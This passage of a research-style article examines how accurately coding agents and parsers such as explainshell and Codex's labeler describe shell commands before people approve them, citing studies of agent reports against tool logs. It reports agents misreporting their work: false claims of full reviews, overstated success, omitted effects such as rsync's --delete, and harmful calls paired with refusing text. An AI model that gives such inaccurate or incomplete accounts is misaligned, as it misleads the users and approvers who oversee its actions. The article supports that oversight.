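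The paper's numbers don't quite match. It says that all 100 descriptions received a correctness score of 1 or 2 in the human evaluation, but its table of ratings shows only 68 such descriptions, 41 for single commands and 27 for scripts. The shares are therefore best read as a rough guide to one small model's mistakes.

Larger models leave out details too. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4.1 described a file search without mentioning `-print0` and `xargs -0`, which together stop the shell tools from splitting file names at spaces. An approver who read that description couldn't tell whether the command had this safeguard.

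### Newer models

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released several generations of stronger models. No published test appears to measure how well 2026 models explain shell commands.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested whether models could predict what a terminal would display after a command, given the session so far. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and scored it on five criteria, including factual accuracy. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.2, GPT-5.4 scored 53.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.5. These scores measure quality, not the percentage of correct answers. Across all the benchmark's task types, models scored lowest on factual accuracy.

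Predicting a command's output is harder than explaining the command in one respect, because the output may depend on files the model has never seen. It can also be much easier. A successful `rm` normally prints nothing, and the rsync command that deletes the photographs also prints nothing, so a model could predict the output of either one perfectly without recognising that it deletes files.

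## How coding agents' accounts of their work compare with their logs

The tests of command explainers used commands that researchers had collected in advance, so they don't show how often a coding agent at work misdescribes a command it is asking permission to run. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have counted those errors in ordinary use.

Researchers have instead compared other text that agents write with the harness's real-time log of their tool calls. Most of this research concerns reports that agents write after finishing a task, which summarize dozens of calls in a few sentences and so inevitably omit most of them. An approval description covers only one call, so the omission rate for reports is a poor guide to how much approval descriptions leave out.

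### Text written just before an action

The closest existing measurement is in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), which compares each action with the "thought" the agent wrote immediately before it. Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs from each of three bug-fixing agents, 2,822 steps in all, and judged by hand whether each action followed logically from the thought. The action did not follow in 1.4% of steps for RepairAgent, 3.2% for OpenHands and 3.7% for AutoCodeRover. In one mismatch, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but then submitted an empty one. The run continued to step 38, although the correct patch was available at step 6.

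This test is lenient for an approver's purposes. An agent that wrote "I'll copy the built site to the server" and then called `rsync` with `--delete` would pass because the call follows from the thought, even though the thought doesn't mention that the command can delete files on the server. The agents are also old (RepairAgent used GPT-3.5), and they wrote the thoughts as working notes rather than as explanations for someone deciding whether to allow the step.

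How researchers read an agent's stated intention can affect the result more than the agent's behaviour does. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the moves that language models announced in poker with the moves they made. A program that searched the models' reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 decisions it could read and 22.0% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The program had often picked up a move that the model mentioned only in passing. When the models had to state the decision on a separate line, the figures were 0.7% and 1.8%. These low figures don't carry over to descriptions of commands, because a poker move is one word from a short list and leaves little room for omission.

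Some models contradict a tool call in the text that accompanies it. *Lumen-bench* (2026) tested the safety of tool-calling models in several languages. Of 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive call, 8.57% paired a harmful action with text that refused or objected to it. Someone who read only the text would think the model had declined. The rate was 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout, 37.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0% for GPT-4.1. The two Llama models account for about half of the contradictions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls in this test, so they have no rate. These contradictions arose in a safety test, whereas an ordinary request to copy a website gives a model no reason to object.

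SPADE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Bu and colleagues, compares the plan an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring the divergence between the two under injected pressure and with simulated tools. The agent declares its plan before acting, much as it describes a command in an approval prompt before running it. But because the test adds pressure, a divergence rate from it would not apply to ordinary work.

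A plan can also change for good reasons. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents abandoned on average 27.7% of their planned steps in the 2,646 real coding sessions where they had stated a plan. The amount of divergence did not predict whether the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A mismatch in an approval prompt is harder to excuse, because the agent writes the description and the command in the same call and learns nothing new in between. This study's method could easily miss such a mismatch because it sorts actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and executing, so copying a site to web01 and copying it to web02 would count as the same type.

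### Descriptions of proposed code changes

A pull request is a set of code changes that someone proposes to merge into a project. Coding agents often write both the changes and their description, which a reviewer may read before deciding whether to merge. The description therefore resembles an approval prompt more than a final report does, although the code already exists and the reviewer can inspect every line.

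In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026), the researchers scored 23,247 pull requests by five agents with the formula:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The task part checks whether the wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. A pull request that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent. If a description mentions new tests when no test file changed, but is otherwise fine, it scores 0 for file types and at most 0.6 overall, just under the limit. A description that names the wrong database could easily get full marks.

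The formula flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Among 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had checked by hand, it flagged only 54.8% of the clearly inconsistent descriptions, and about a quarter of its flags were wrong. The true share is therefore probably higher than 1.7%, and it would be even higher if it included partly inconsistent descriptions. The flagged share ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

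Gong and colleagues then classified 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the main problem was a claimed change that the code did not contain. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% were placeholder or generic text. Claimed but missing changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understatement made up 52.8% of Cursor's. The researchers advise reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the missing changes may be work that the agent announced but never did. Understatement more closely resembles the rsync description that leaves out the deletion.

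### What final reports leave out

SWE-chat is a public collection of real coding sessions, 82.9% of them with Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used it to compare agents' final messages with 355,942 logged tool calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the claims from each message, and fixed rules and a language model together matched them to actions in the log. Across the 5,115 sessions with both a final message and a log, the average message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

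Much of that figure comes from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, a report of that length can cover no more than 7% of such a session, even if every claim is true. The method also gives reading a file the same weight as deleting a directory. Only 1,148 of the logged actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's shared history. The study doesn't give an omission rate for those commands, which is the rate an approver would most want.

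The study also offers weak evidence that when agents depart from their plans, they describe what they intended instead of what they did, an error that would matter a great deal in an approval prompt. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its report mentions all three steps, then three of three match the plan and two of three match the log. The study's index is the first fraction minus the second, or 0.33 here. Across 2,327 sessions, the index had a correlation of 0.55 with how far the work diverged from the plan. The evidence is weak because part of that correlation is built into the index. If the log contains every planned step in order, then anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so the index can't be positive.

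Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader could learn from the reports instead of counting the actions they mention. Agents worked on 37 software issues, and the researchers examined each run at four points. From the record up to each point, a language model extracted facts, such as a failed attempt or a remaining risk, and wrote questions about them. A model then answered the same 4,799 questions using different amounts of the record:

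| What the model could see | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

The gap remained at the end of the 30 runs that produced a verified fix, where the scores were 57.1% with the reports and 91.9% with the full record. Many of the questions might concern details that no supervisor needs, so the researchers had two language models label a sample for relevance to supervision. Among the questions that both models labeled relevant, the gap was still 36.1 percentage points. This design always gives the full record some advantage because the questions come from it. The 37 tasks were also not a random sample.

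When reports failed to convey a fact, they more often mentioned the matter in too little detail than left it out entirely. Two people examined 195 of these missing facts. They estimated that insufficient detail accounted for 55.4% and 59.2% of the gap, and complete omission for 42.1% and 33.7%. In one run, the agent wrote two test scripts with different purposes. Its report mentioned a test with a fake version of the database program `psql`, but did not make clear which scripts existed or what each one did.

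Xu and colleagues also tried to repair such reports. Adding a bare mention of the missing fact made no detectable difference to the scores, but adding evidence from the record raised them by 18.9 points compared with the bare mention. A description of a command could likewise touch on an effect without telling the approver enough about it. "Sync the site with web01" hints at what `--delete` does, since syncing can involve deletion, but an approver couldn't tell from it whether the command will remove any files. A rater who only checks whether the description touches on an effect would still pass it.

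The agents themselves scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them the questions directly, so they had the information but left it out of their accounts. A harness could similarly ask an agent whether a pending command deletes anything, instead of relying on the description it volunteers. This study doesn't show whether that would work, because its questions were about events already in the record, and a pending command hasn't run yet.

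### Claims that the log contradicts

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents disclose unfinished work. They asked twelve models to review collections of files (for example, to audit the security of a billing service) and to explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

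Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged what the agent told the user about its coverage. The table shows the results for the runs with unread files.

| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Didn't disclose it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
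| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Overall, the agents gave a misleading account in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, either by claiming a full review or by not disclosing the gap. Grok made the fewest false claims of the four models in the table, but it left the user uninformed about the gap in 54 runs. Claude Opus always addressed the gap in some way, but did so falsely more than half the time. A study of approval descriptions would therefore need to count omissions as well as false statements.

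Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably lead to false claims. The percentages are therefore probably well above the rate for everyday tasks.

Companies that develop these models now track similar behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 family on "false completion claims" in its system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a model. According to the Opus 5 card, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (subagents are other agents to which it gives part of the work). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.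 These measures cover a model's claims about what it has achieved, so a good result would not show that its descriptions are accurate when it asks for approval.

OpenAI attributed one case of this behaviour, false claims by an earlier model, o3, about its own actions, to training in which graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. That incentive doesn't apply in the same way to an approval prompt, where the agent has no result to exaggerate. An agent might still learn to write descriptions that people approve quickly, if training rewards finished tasks and refusals stop it from finishing them. None of the studies here tested for that.

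### Kinds of false claim in real sessions

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions, including those in SWE-chat, for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, and 22.58% of them involved an agent misreporting its own work. This percentage is a share of developers' objections, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false. It also leaves out false statements that developers believed or corrected without comment.

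*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 claims from the SWE-chat complaints in that category. It includes only cases in which the agent conceded that its claim had been wrong or unsupported. The last column of this table gives the nearest equivalent in a description of a pending command.

| Type of claim | Share | Example from a report | Equivalent in an approval prompt |
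|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when part of the page still had the old controls | A promise about the outcome, such as "Fixes the login error" |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when there were ten | A wrong number of files or a wrong account of what the command changes |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | A program prints no completion message in a trial run, when it does | A wrong account of what an option does |
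| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An edit to one part of the interface, reported as an edit to another | A wrong target |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. Overstated success is the most common type, but it has the weakest equivalent before a command runs. An approver can treat "Fixes the login error" as a hope, but has no reason to doubt the name of a server. The shares may also reflect what developers notice, since they soon find out that a fix doesn't work but may never learn that an explanation of an option was wrong.

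An agent can act on the wrong target even when most of its work is sound. In one session, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The upload command succeeded, but it sent the work to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy. A description such as "Upload the merged changes to the pull request", shown before the command ran, would have contained the same error.

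Yang and colleagues also sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat to estimate how common false claims are without relying on complaints. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). They also tested an automated detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its published accuracy figures imply that they had labelled a smaller share of individual claims, about a fifth, as unfaithful.

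Even that rate can't substitute for the missing error rate for approval descriptions, because it comes from reports about long tasks, and many of the claims concern whether the work succeeded. An agent describing a pending command should make fewer errors because it has the command at hand and doesn't need to recall dozens of earlier steps. But it also has to predict what the command will do, whereas an agent reporting after a command has run can read the output and correct itself.

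The studies of real sessions also share data. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich relied on SWE-chat, as did Yang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it. The developers whose sessions are in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and most of them used Claude Code. If Claude Code reports its work differently from other agents, that will affect the results of all three studies.

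### A study that would measure the missing rate

A direct study would start with approval prompts from the everyday work of developers who agree to take part. For each prompt, the harness would save the exact text on the screen, the full tool call and a copy of the relevant files at that moment. The sample should include prompts the developer refused, which may contain some of the worst descriptions.

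The researchers would then run each command in an isolated copy of the environment to see what it does, and an expert would read it for effects that appear only under other conditions. Raters should list the material effects and targets before they see the agent's sentence, because a plausible sentence could influence what they look for. The list for the rsync command would include the deletion, so "Copy the built site to the server" would be scored as having no false statements and one omitted effect. Two people should rate each prompt independently and mark the command uninspectable if nobody can establish its effects.

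The raters would need a rule for effects that usually follow from a command. In Yang and colleagues' sample, an agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The annotators accepted this because the command normally creates that file and had run successfully, but the automated detector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file. Every description of a pending command relies on such expectations, so a rule that disallowed them would reject nearly all descriptions.

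Language models could rate a much larger sample than people could, but their ratings would first need careful checking. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared their model's verdicts with hand coding on 99 claims. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, compared with only 36% in the hand coding, so they drew no conclusions from its estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. Yang and colleagues' detector, which used GPT-6 Astra and instructions based on known types of error, did far better, finding 87.0% of the unfaithful claims. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 59.7%.

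Sampling is the other difficulty. Suppose 60 of 2,000 randomly chosen descriptions are faulty, a rate of 3%. The 95% margin of error, if the prompts are independent, is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0075

or about 0.75 percentage points, which is precise enough. But if irreversible commands are as rare among the prompts as they are in SWE-chat, the sample will contain only about six of them. They are probably more common among prompts, because harnesses let many harmless commands through without asking. Even at ten times the SWE-chat rate, there would be only about 65.

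The researchers should sample irreversible commands separately and report their error rate alongside the overall one. If these commands made up 3% of prompts and 20% of their descriptions were faulty, compared with 2% for everything else, the overall rate would be 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 2.5%. That figure would hide the high error rate among irreversible commands. Prompts from the same session also tend to resemble one another, so the true margin of error would be wider than a formula that assumes independent prompts would give.

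A first attempt might take less work if it used existing logs. Claude Code's shell tool takes a description with each command, and Claude Code produced most of the sessions in SWE-chat. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich list the tool name, file path and command among the recorded details of each call but do not mention the description, so someone would first have to check whether the raw transcripts preserve it. If they do, raters could look for wrong targets, contradictions and unexplained options such as `--delete`. They could not tell whether `/srv/site/` held any photographs at the time, because nobody can restore the original environment from the transcripts.

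Neither version would show much about the effect of injected content, since ordinary sessions probably contain few attacks. To measure that risk, researchers would need a separate experiment in which they plant instructions themselves and compare how agents describe the same commands with and without them.

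## Explaining a command by parsing it

Fixed code can also explain a command, without a language model writing any of the text. The best-known example is explainshell, a website and open-source program by Idan Kamara. It divides a command into parts and shows the manual passage that covers each one. The result is a derived description, because it depends only on the command and the manual. wiert.me's *explainshell.com* (2021) attributes the site's success to parsing both the command line and the manual pages.

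### How the parser reads a command

Before a program can look up an option, it has to work out which words are options and which command they belong to. It has to parse the line rather than just split it at spaces, because shell commands can contain other commands. In `echo $(rm notes.txt)`, the shell runs the part inside `$(...)` first and passes its output to `echo`, so a line that appears to print something deletes a file.

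For this step, explainshell uses bashlex, a Python library that Kamara wrote for the purpose by porting Bash's own parser. Bashlex doesn't execute anything. It produces a syntax tree, which records which parts of the command contain which others. The tree for the line above has a node for the `echo` command and, inside that command's second word, another node for `rm`, so later steps can find the deletion.

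The bashlex documentation compares the library with shlex, a simpler tool that splits a line into words, on the command `cat <(echo "a $(echo b)") | tee`. The `<(...)` part runs a command and presents its output as if it were a file. Bashlex keeps that part together, but shlex breaks it into `<(echo` and `a $(echo b))`, neither of which means anything alone. explainshell's earlier parser couldn't handle `$(...)`.

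bashlex still doesn't cover all of Bash's grammar. Its developers say it doesn't support arithmetic expressions and takes some complicated uses of variables literally. The README of Parable, a rival parser, also lists arrays and here-documents (blocks of text passed to a command) among bashlex's failures. Parable's developers modified Bash 5.3 to reveal its syntax tree, and they test their parser against it. They argue that for security "95% coverage is 100% inadequate". They have an interest in making bashlex look weak, but the point is reasonable. Gaps in coverage matter most when a parser produces a wrong tree without an error, because a harness can at least tell the approver when parsing has failed.

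### How options get out of the manual

Manual pages are written for people, and their layout varies from program to program, so the tool processes each page in advance and stores the options it finds in a database. In an early version, a classifier trained on 994 examples judged whether each paragraph contained options, and other code then extracted them. *Ever wanted man pages that actually help?* (Schöler, 2016) quotes the site's description from that period, which gives its coverage as 29,761 manual pages and acknowledges "errors here and there", especially where a page had an unusual layout.

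Language models have since taken over much of this work. A version of explainshell's README from around April 2026 offered two methods. One read the formatting codes in the manual's source, which was fast but handled some layouts poorly. The other sent the page to a language model and was more accurate, according to the README. By May, the instructions covered only the language model method.

The model receives the text of a manual page and returns the line numbers of each option's entry. Ordinary code then copies those lines from the page to make the explanation. According to the project, this makes hallucinations "structurally impossible", which is true of the wording because every sentence comes from the manual. But the model can still overlook an option or choose the wrong lines, and a selection that ends too early could cut off a warning. Missed options also caused the false rejections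 in *Look Before You Leap*.

The project's testing instructions, explainshell's *eval-llm*, allow for such errors. Before accepting a change to the extraction process, a developer runs the old and new versions on 12 manual pages and compares how many options each finds. A difference of two options on a single page is usually noise. A change of more than 10% on one page, or a shift in the same direction on several pages, needs investigation. Losing `--delete` changes the count by the same amount as losing an obscure display setting, so the developer also compares the model's responses for suspicious pages.

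Users of the site don't see this variation between queries because the developers run the model when they process a manual. The same command then gets the same text until the developers update the database or the code.

### The rsync command, part by part

Here is the command that copies the website and deletes the photographs:

```
rsync -a --delete build/ web01:/srv/site/
```

In the notation that bashlex uses, its syntax tree should look like this, with the numbers marking where each part starts and ends:

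```
CommandNode(pos=(0, 41), parts=[
  WordNode(pos=(0, 5), word='rsync'),
  WordNode(pos=(6, 8), word='-a'),
  WordNode(pos=(9, 17), word='--delete'),
  WordNode(pos=(18, 24), word='build/'),
  WordNode(pos=(25, 41), word='web01:/srv/site/'),
])
```

In the tree, `--delete` and `web01` are both just words that Bash will pass to a program, with nothing to identify the first as an option or the second as a server. explainshell fills in some of this information by taking `rsync` as the program's name, finding the manual page for that name and trying to match the remaining words to the options on it.

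The table below shows the result, reconstructed from these documented steps rather than copied from the site's output. The text for `rsync` comes from the rsync project's manual, and the text for `--delete` comes from the option summary in Computer Hope's *Linux rsync command*. The full manual entries are longer.

| Part of the command | Matching text |
|---|---|
| `rsync` | "a fast, versatile, remote (and local) file-copying tool" |
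| `-a` | Archive mode, which copies folders with their contents and keeps details such as permissions and times |
| `--delete` | "delete extraneous files from dest dirs" |
| `build/` | Probably none, because it isn't an option |
| `web01:/srv/site/` | Probably none, because it isn't an option |

The approver now learns about the deletion that "Copy the built site to the server" left out. The option's description appears as long as the database contains the option, so the method doesn't depend on a model deciding that the deletion is worth mentioning.

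However, the text doesn't identify the files at risk. It would be the same whether `/srv/site/uploads/` held ten thousand photographs or didn't exist. The word "extraneous" could also mislead someone who doesn't know rsync, because it sounds like leftover junk, but here it includes the visitors' photographs.

The program itself could list the files that a real run would delete, in a trial run (`--dry-run` or `-n`) with detailed output. But a trial run has to contact the server, so it goes beyond parsing and may need separate permission.

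### The labels that Codex computes

Coding agents also compute much shorter descriptions. Codex sorts simple commands into fixed categories for display in its interface. core-agent-ide's *parse_command.rs* (2025), from a project derived from Codex, contains the code for this, though OpenAI's current version may differ. According to a comment in the code, the goal is to give the user a readable gist of the command, and the parsing is "slightly lossy".

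Docs.rs' *codex-protocol 0.63.0*, the documentation for one release of the data format, lists four labels. `Read` comes with a file's name and path, `ListFiles` with an optional folder, and `Search` with an optional search term and location. `Unknown` comes with only the command. An early version, in Docs.rs' *parse_command.rs*, also had labels such as `Noop`, a programmer's term for something that does nothing.

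The rules mostly depend on the program's name and a few of its options. A change by Ahmed Ibrahim in core-agent-ide's *codex-rs* extended them. `tree`, `du` and `git ls-files` count as listing files, and so do `find` and `fd` when the command has no search term. `grep`, `ag` and `git grep` count as searching. The code can also extract the inner command from a wrapper such as `bash -lc "..."`. When one line contains several commands, it labels them in the order they run.

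The tests that accompany the code specify what some commands should produce:

| Command | Label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| `git grep TODO src` | `Search`, for "TODO" in `src` | Well |
| `git ls-files src` | `ListFiles`, in `src` | Well |
| `git status` | `Unknown`, with the command | Uninformative; the command reports which files have changed |
| `echo foo > bar` | `Unknown`, with the command | Uninformative; the command replaces the contents of `bar` |
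| `rg --version` | `Search`, with no term or location | Wrong; the command prints a version number |

When no rule fits, the label is `Unknown` and the interface can fall back on the command text. This is a sensible default, but a command labeled `Unknown` may still be inspectable. For example, the effects of `git status` are easy to establish, but Codex has no label for them. An approver who sees `Unknown` therefore can't tell whether the command is hard to interpret or just outside Codex's categories.

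Even the fallback text may be incomplete. For `git status | wc -l`, which counts the lines of the status report, the tests expect only `git status`. Omitting the line count is harmless, but omitting a step such as `xargs rm`, which deletes the files named in its input, would be dangerous. A harness that shows a shortened command should also make the full one available.

The rsync command would presumably get `Unknown`, because none of the four labels covers copying or deleting. The labels are most informative for commands that read, list or search, which usually change nothing, whereas the commands that most need approval tend to write, delete or send something. For example, a sample approval request from November 2025 in the code's history labels `touch /tmp/should-trigger-approval`, which creates an empty file, as "unknown". Only the separate `reason` field described the effect in plain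 language: "Need to create file in /tmp which is outside workspace sandbox".

A label can also be falsely reassuring if its rule ignores an option that changes what a program does. `find logs` lists the contents of a folder, but `find logs -delete` deletes them. `sed` usually prints text, but with `-i` it rewrites the file. A rule based only on the program's name would label both the deletion and the rewrite as harmless. If a harness used that label to decide whether to ask for approval, it would run the command without asking.

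### What the parser can't see

Option lookup works only for programs whose manual is in the database. The database probably has no manual for a company's own `deploy` program or for a script the agent wrote a minute ago. Having the manual isn't always enough either. For example, the npm manual doesn't cover what a given project's `npm test` script does.

A program's name may also be misleading. Shells let users define aliases, which replace one command with another. If a user's settings turn `rsync` into `rsync --delete`, then `rsync -a build/ web01:/srv/site/` can delete files even though the command shown doesn't include `--delete`. Bash ignores aliases by default when another program starts it with `bash -c`, as Gemini CLI does, so this problem may be uncommon with agents. But a different program installed under the name `rsync` would cause the same confusion. Parable's README acknowledges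 that aliases, shell settings and conditions at run time can all change what a correctly parsed command does.

A parser that reads only the command can't tell which files or folders its variables and wildcards stand for. In `rsync -a --delete "$SRC" "$DEST"`, it can report the names of the variables but not the folders they refer to. The shell replaces a wildcard pattern such as `*.c` with a list of matching files before it starts the program, as the rsync manual explains, and the parser doesn't have that list. A harness could look up some of these values just before execution, but not all of them, since no analysis can predict the effects of every command.

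Code in another language is usually opaque to a shell parser. Consider this command:

```
python3 -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('uploads')"
```

The command deletes the folder `uploads`, but Bash's grammar treats everything inside the quotation marks as one word. Python's manual can be used to explain that `-c` runs the code that follows, but not that this code deletes a folder. Codex has a narrow rule that labels Python code as `ListFiles` if it goes through a folder's files. But a program that deletes files may also begin by going through them, so such a rule has to check what the code does with each file. Separate parsers could handle the other languages. According to wiert.me, explainshell's companion showthedocs parses languages such as SQL in much more depth but supports only a few of them.

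Different versions of a program may have different options, and the manual may not match the installed version. Ubuntu, for example, publishes an rsync manual for package version 3.2.7-0ubuntu0.22.04.4. explainshell stores its manuals by operating system and release, so a user can restrict a search to the right one. Choosing the right manual is harder in the website example because rsync has to be on both the laptop and web01, which may have different versions. The version of Bash matters too. Parable's developers test against Bash 5.3, but macOS comes with version 3.2.

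Accurate explanations of each part may still mislead the reader about the whole command. Adding `-n` to the website command gives `rsync -a -n --delete build/ web01:/srv/site/`. The explanation of `--delete` is still "delete extraneous files from dest dirs", but the command deletes nothing because `-n` makes it a trial run. A parser could combine the two correctly if a programmer wrote a rule for it, but with simple lookup, the approver has to notice that one option cancels the effect of the other.

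Explaining a command part by part can also make equivalent commands look different. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues, 2025) compares `du -s .` with `du -d 0 -h`, which both report how much disk space the current folder uses. An explanation of the first would mention a summary, while an explanation of the second would mention a depth limit and readable units, so someone new to `du` might not realise that the commands do the same job.

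### Choosing between a parser and a model

The main advantage of a parser is that its errors are repeatable. If a lookup tool omits an option, a developer can reproduce the error and correct the database for everyone. A model may describe the same command well one time and poorly the next, and a new prompt or further training that fixes the description of one command may affect others unpredictably.

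Someone still has to recognise a repeatable error. The test for `rg --version` passes only if the parser labels the command as a search, so correcting the parser would make the test fail until a developer changed it. A parser's code can also be hard for a person to check. The comment above the Codex parser tells developers to add tests and let Codex fix the implementation rather than review the code by hand. Parable's developers built their 11,000-line parser almost entirely with AI assistance. In both projects, confidence in the parser has to come mainly from the tests.

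A model is better than a parser at combining the parts of a command and suggesting its purpose. For `find /workspace -type f -amin +60`, looking up the options would explain the file type and the time limit separately. Westenfelder and colleagues pair the command with a sentence that covers all of it: "List files in the /workspace directory that were accessed over an hour ago." A model can produce such a sentence, and an agent that knows the user's request can add what the list is for. A parser can't add this because the command doesn't include it.

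However, writing a correct sentence of this kind is hard. Westenfelder and colleagues consider translating Bash into English as difficult as translating English into Bash. They cite 2024 research in which GPT-4 failed to judge whether two commands were equivalent because it couldn't predict what they would do. Newer models may well do better.

People make similar mistakes. Westenfelder and colleagues checked 224 pairs of instructions and commands that earlier researchers had selected by hand, and found that in 67 of them (30%) the command either didn't run or didn't do what the instruction described. So a description written by a person isn't necessarily a reliable standard for judging a model's.

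The agent's sentence gives the purpose of the website command, which the manual's text for `--delete` does not. An approver who saw both would have reason to ask which files on web01 count as extraneous.

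## Why some commands cannot be fully described before they run

An approver can't tell from the rsync command alone which files on web01 count as extraneous, because that depends on what the two folders contain when the command runs. The command does at least name the folders. An approver learns much less from `make deploy`. The program `make` looks up a name in a project file called the Makefile and runs the commands it finds there, and "deploy" is just a name some programmer chose.

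Suppose the Makefile contains this:

```make
TARGET ?= web01

deploy:
	npm run build
	rsync -a --delete build/ $(TARGET):/srv/site/
	ssh $(TARGET) /srv/tools/after-deploy.sh
	curl -s tools.example/notify.sh | sh
```

The `ssh` line runs a script that is stored on the server. The `curl` line downloads a script from another company's server and passes it straight to the shell, which runs it. The effects of the two words now depend on things in at least five places:

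| Line | What its effects depend on | Can the harness find out beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| `TARGET ?= web01` | Whether the user's environment already defines `TARGET`, which would replace web01 | Yes, by reading the variable |
| `npm run build` | The project's build script and the packages it uses | Often, but there may be a lot of code |
| `rsync ...` | The files in both folders | Yes, if it may contact the server |
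| `ssh ...` | A script on the server and the state of the server | Only if it may read the script there |
| `curl ... \| sh` | Whatever tools.example sends back | Not for certain |

### Missing information

Some of this information exists outside the command, and a harness can get it by checking at the right moment. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues faced the same problem in trying to speed up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. They moved the analysis from before the script starts to while it is running, when the values of variables and the output of inner commands are known.

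Waiting doesn't help when a command depends on a reply that a server hasn't sent yet. The harness could download `notify.sh` in advance, but tools.example might send a different script a minute later. Saving the first copy and running that one would prevent this. But if the saved script requests further instructions from the server, nothing on the laptop determines what they will be.

### The mathematical limit

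A describer can fail even when it has every file and no network is involved. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem applies to questions such as "Will it delete a file?" It does not apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains `rm`, which a simple search can answer.

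The case of deletion has a short proof. Assume that someone has written a perfect describer of deletions. Given any program, along with its input, the describer always finishes and correctly answers whether running that program would ever delete a file. Now take any program P and write a new program Q around it:

```
simulate P, step by step, using imaginary files
delete notes.txt
```

The simulation is harmless because Q records P's deletions in memory instead of carrying them out. Q's one real deletion is on its last line, which it reaches only if P halts. So Q deletes a file if and only if P halts. Anyone can write Q by pasting P into a template, without running either program. The describer's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P halts, for any P.

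But no program can decide that for every P. The standard argument goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. Suppose a program called `halts` could do it. We could then write another program, D, that reads a program's text and uses `halts` to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D loops forever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if `halts` returns that D will finish, and stops if `halts` returns that it won't. `halts` is wrong either way, so it can't exist, and neither can the perfect describer. If the last line of Q is replaced with one that sends an email, the same argument shows that no program can always determine whether another program will send an email.

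The difficulty doesn't require a long or obscure program:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two prime numbers:
    n = n + 2
delete the folder uploads
```

This program deletes the folder only if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. A describer would have to settle the conjecture to describe these four lines correctly.

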